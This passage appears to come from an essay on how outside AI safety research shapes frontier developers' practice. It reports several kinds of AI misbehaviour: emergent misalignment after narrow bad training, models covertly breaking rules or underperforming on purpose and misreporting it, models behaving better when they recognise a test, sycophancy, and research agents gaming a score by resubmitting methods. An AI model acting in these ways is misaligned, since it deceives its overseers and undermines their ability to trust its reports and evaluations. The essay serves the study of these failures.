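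They first showed that the problem wasn't limited to code. Training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect, while training on good advice about the same subjects did not. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separated the model's internal activity into 2.1 million patterns, or features, many of which a person can recognise. They measured how active each feature was before and after the harmful training and kept the 1,000 whose activity had grown most. They then turned each one up or down to see whether the model's answers changed. Ten features had a strong effect in both directions.

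The most powerful feature was most active on passages in which morally dubious characters speak, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. When they turned it up in the ordinary GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers without any harmful training. Turning it down in the misaligned models made them behave better. These experiments are much stronger evidence that the feature contributes to misalignment than a correlation would be.

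Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from the text it first trains on. Training it to give bad answers strengthens a character who would give them, and that character has other bad habits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar pattern in several other models, where features for sarcasm and manipulation grew stronger and those for refusal grew weaker. But most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment.

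The misalignment was easy to undo. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training it on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, reduced the share to 0.5%.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) also suggests using the toxic persona feature as the basis for an early-warning system during training. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test did not detect misalignment until a quarter of the health advice, or three-quarters of the code, was bad. Wang and colleagues caution that theirs was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for.

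OpenAI named the outside researchers' study as its starting point and tested its own models for the problem, so the study's influence rates the middle grade. It would rate the highest grade if OpenAI regularly used an early-warning system, but OpenAI only proposed one.

### A remedy for Claude

Some of the original researchers later looked for a way to prevent the problem. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every harmful training example before fine-tuning. When they tested the model without that instruction, it was far less malicious than a model fine-tuned on the unchanged examples.

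In a simpler experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model learned to write in capitals but went on answering in English. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. An educational request likewise accounts for insecure code, which would explain why the models in the original comparison stayed well behaved.

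Even after the technique was applied, a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could make the model give malicious answers, and Tan and colleagues couldn't fully explain why.

Anthropic's researchers had been studying the same idea at about the same time. On its alignment blog, Anthropic credits Tan and colleagues with the name "inoculation prompting" and with showing that the technique can prevent emergent misalignment. In November 2025 the company published a study of models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved much more widely, and said it had begun using the technique in training Claude.

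A change to Claude's training is the highest grade of influence. The outside researchers can't take all the credit, since Anthropic might well have made the change without them. But they were the first to show that a narrow bad habit could spread in this way, using a customer account at a rival company.

### Apollo and OpenAI train models not to break rules covertly

An outside team can do less alone when the remedy has to be applied to a developer's most advanced models. Apollo Research, a London evaluator with a few dozen staff at most, wanted to know whether training could stop models from secretly breaking rules. In September 2025 it published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* jointly with OpenAI.

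The study concerned covert actions, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts something that matters. For example, a model might do badly on a test on purpose and then report that it had tried its best. OpenAI trained versions of two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall and reason about a short set of rules against deception before acting. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 settings, that were unlike the training examples.

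The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The tests were designed to elicit covert actions, so ordinary users wouldn't encounter them at these rates.

The main reason to doubt the improvement is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. After the training, o3's reasoning mentioned being tested more often. The researchers altered the reasoning to check whether this mattered, and found that the models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested than when they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising the tests.

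To illustrate the possible effect with invented figures, suppose a model recognises three-quarters of its tests and behaves perfectly in them, but acts covertly in 1.6% of the rest. Its measured rate of covert action would be 0.4%, like o3's. In real work that never looked like a test, the rate would be 1.6%, four times as high.

Apollo could have written all of the tests without OpenAI, but it needed OpenAI to retrain o3 and to share the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI hides from ordinary customers. Without that reasoning, nobody would have known how often the model suspected it was being tested. OpenAI could also have ended the project at any time by withdrawing access, whereas the team that discovered emergent misalignment needed little more than a customer account.

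OpenAI tested the remedy on experimental copies of its models, so the study reached the middle grade. Within weeks it also reached the lowest grade at a competitor, Anthropic, whose *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) cites it in a footnote. Anthropic corrected the footnote in October because it had named the wrong first author. Anthropic also examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise tests, but it was already concerned about this before Apollo's study came out.

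### Goodfire and Conjecture

Investors may also pay for outside safety research if customers will buy the results. Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, sells interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It raised $50 million in April 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026, when investors valued it at $1.25 billion. Its customers include the Arc Institute, which wanted to know what its DNA model had learned, and the Japanese internet company Rakuten, which uses Goodfire's methods to detect personal data in users' messages to its AI.

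Neither customer is a frontier developer, which helps Goodfire's independence because it can earn money without pleasing OpenAI or Anthropic. But for the same reason, most of its commercial success is little evidence of what frontier developers do in practice. The clearest uptake by a frontier developer came in November 2026, when OpenAI chose Goodfire to study its models during training. This counts as the middle grade at most, since the work has hardly begun.

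OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. It evidently thinks highly of Goodfire's skills. But Anthropic invested in Goodfire's 2025 round, so a company partly owned by Anthropic is now looking inside OpenAI's models. The stake is small and OpenAI presumably knew about it, but an accountant with a similar tie to a client's main competitor would have to declare it.

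Conjecture raised roughly $10 million when it started in London in 2022. Its investors included Daniel Gross, who later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. The company planned to fund alignment research by selling products. In December 2022, three of its researchers, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, published an early report on using sparse autoencoders to separate a model's features. OpenAI later used the same kind of tool to find the toxic persona in GPT-4o.

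In early 2023, Conjecture announced a new main plan to build AI systems that reason in steps a person can follow, which it called cognitive emulation. Sharkey left, co-founded Apollo and later joined Goodfire. In the autumn of 2023, Anthropic and a separate group of outsiders each published influential work on sparse autoencoders, and OpenAI applied a sparse autoencoder to GPT-4 the following year.

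Conjecture gave up a promising line of research a few months before it became popular. It presented the change as a better route to safe AI, and that may have been its only reason. Anthropic had been thinking along similar lines in 2022, so the method would probably have spread without Conjecture. Any influence Conjecture had came from a report it released for free, which earned its investors nothing.

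Through luck or skill, Goodfire has had more success than Conjecture in finding customers who want what its researchers study. Conjecture's early products included a speech transcription tool that had little to do with alignment and took its engineers' time away from research.

### Direct preference optimisation

Developers adopt an outside method most readily when it makes their work cheaper. The best example is *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which simplified how developers train models on human preferences. Its six authors, all at Stanford, tested the method on models that were small even then, with at most 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

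Under the usual method, people choose which of two answers they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. The main model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the main model learns by trial and error to get higher scores without changing too much from its original version. The process is expensive and often unstable.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needs neither the reward model nor the trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the main model's own probabilities already imply a reward. Let *a* be how many times as likely the model has become to give the preferred answer since training began, and *b* the same for the rejected answer. The model then implies that people will choose the preferred answer with probability

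*a*^*β* / (*a*^*β* + *b*^*β*),

where *β* sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. Training simply adjusts the model until this probability is high for the pairs that people actually judged.

For example, suppose the model has become twice as likely to give the preferred answer and half as likely to give the rejected one, so *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.5. If *β* is 1, the implied probability is 2/2.5, or 80%. If *β* is 0.5, the same shift gives only 67%, so the model has to move further from its starting point to reach 80%.

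In the tests, DPO did at least as well as the usual method at controlling the tone of a text, summarising, and answering single questions. Meta used it to train the Llama 3 models in 2024, and OpenAI added it to its fine-tuning service that December.

DPO therefore reached the highest grade on an academic budget, but it's an easy case, because even a company indifferent to the public would adopt a cheaper training method. DPO also trains a model to give whatever answers the people comparing them prefer, so it can make the model more honest or just more flattering.

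### Why these successes don't give a success rate

The table compares the five findings. None came from a large team, and the teams' budgets had little to do with the grade they reached.

| Finding | Team and money | Access to models | Highest grade reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergent misalignment | Nine authors, several at a nonprofit with a $1.2 million grant | A fine-tuning service open to any customer | Highest, with credit shared for the remedy |
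| Training against covert actions | Apollo, partly on grants, with OpenAI | Retrained versions of o3 and o4-mini, with their full reasoning | Middle |
| Early work on sparse autoencoders | Three authors at Conjecture, on investors' money | Small models | Middle, with credit shared among several teams |
| Goodfire's interpretability methods | A company with about $200 million from investors | OpenAI's models in training, since November 2026 | Middle at most |
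| Direct preference optimisation | Six academics | Models of up to 6 billion parameters | Highest |

This section includes only cases that developers took notice of, so it doesn't show how often such work succeeds. Five successes would be a superb record from 20 attempts but a poor one from 1,000. Most of the 200 or more technical projects that Coefficient Giving funded in 2025 will probably never change how anyone trains a model. Most of the failures also had small teams and small budgets, so these successes alone don't mean that donors should simply fund more small teams.

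The grades also favour surprising behaviours that anyone can reproduce for $60, because news of them spreads quickly. A proof that a popular method can't work might be more valuable and still not be mentioned in a system card.

### When AI agents do the research

Small teams have relied on good ideas that developers hadn't thought of. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could supply such ideas instead. The August study, done for Anthropic, covered ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

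For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the published research, proposing and trying ways to train a small open model, and sharing the results. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on one Nvidia H200 chip. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

Each test measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests (for three tests, the cube root of their product), so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on the third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 33%.

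On all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three, no human idea improved the safety score without damaging the model's general abilities.

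The contest favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. A person who could try 150 variations would do better too. Another comparison was more worrying for human researchers. It started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 from the agents' own, and the human ideas made no difference.

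The agents were also cheap to run, at about $4 an hour each, while Anthropic paid the human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960. Training for the 150 attempts would take about 75 hours of chip time, or $300 if a chip rents for $4 an hour. A complete search would then cost about $1,260, slightly more than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The grant that helped to start Evans's group would pay for more than 900 such searches.

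Team size matters much less than it did for failures that researchers already know how to measure, and a small nonprofit can still afford the computing. Chen and colleagues' team had only three human authors, and they have published their code.

Access to models is harder to buy. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. The resulting model had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This experiment was much closer to frontier practice than any of the agents' work on small open models, but no outsider could have run it without Anthropic's permission.

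Computing power may matter more later, because some failures appear only after a model has been working for days. If each attempt needed 100 chips for two days, 150 attempts would cost $2.9 million at the same price per chip. Frontier developers could pay that many times over, but most nonprofits would have to choose one problem and hope that studying it led to a useful finding.

The agents also need monitoring. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught these cases, but more determined cheating might have gone undetected. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) also worry about honest mistakes. Much of alignment research has no clear test of success, so agents could produce convincing work with an error that neither they nor their human supervisors notice.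 Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, now leads Resolution.

The agents also needed someone to tell them what to fix. Chen and colleagues list unknown failures among the main weaknesses of their approach, since an agent can't improve its score on a test that doesn't exist yet. In January 2025, for example, there was no standard test of whether a model that wrote insecure code would also express a desire to rule the world.
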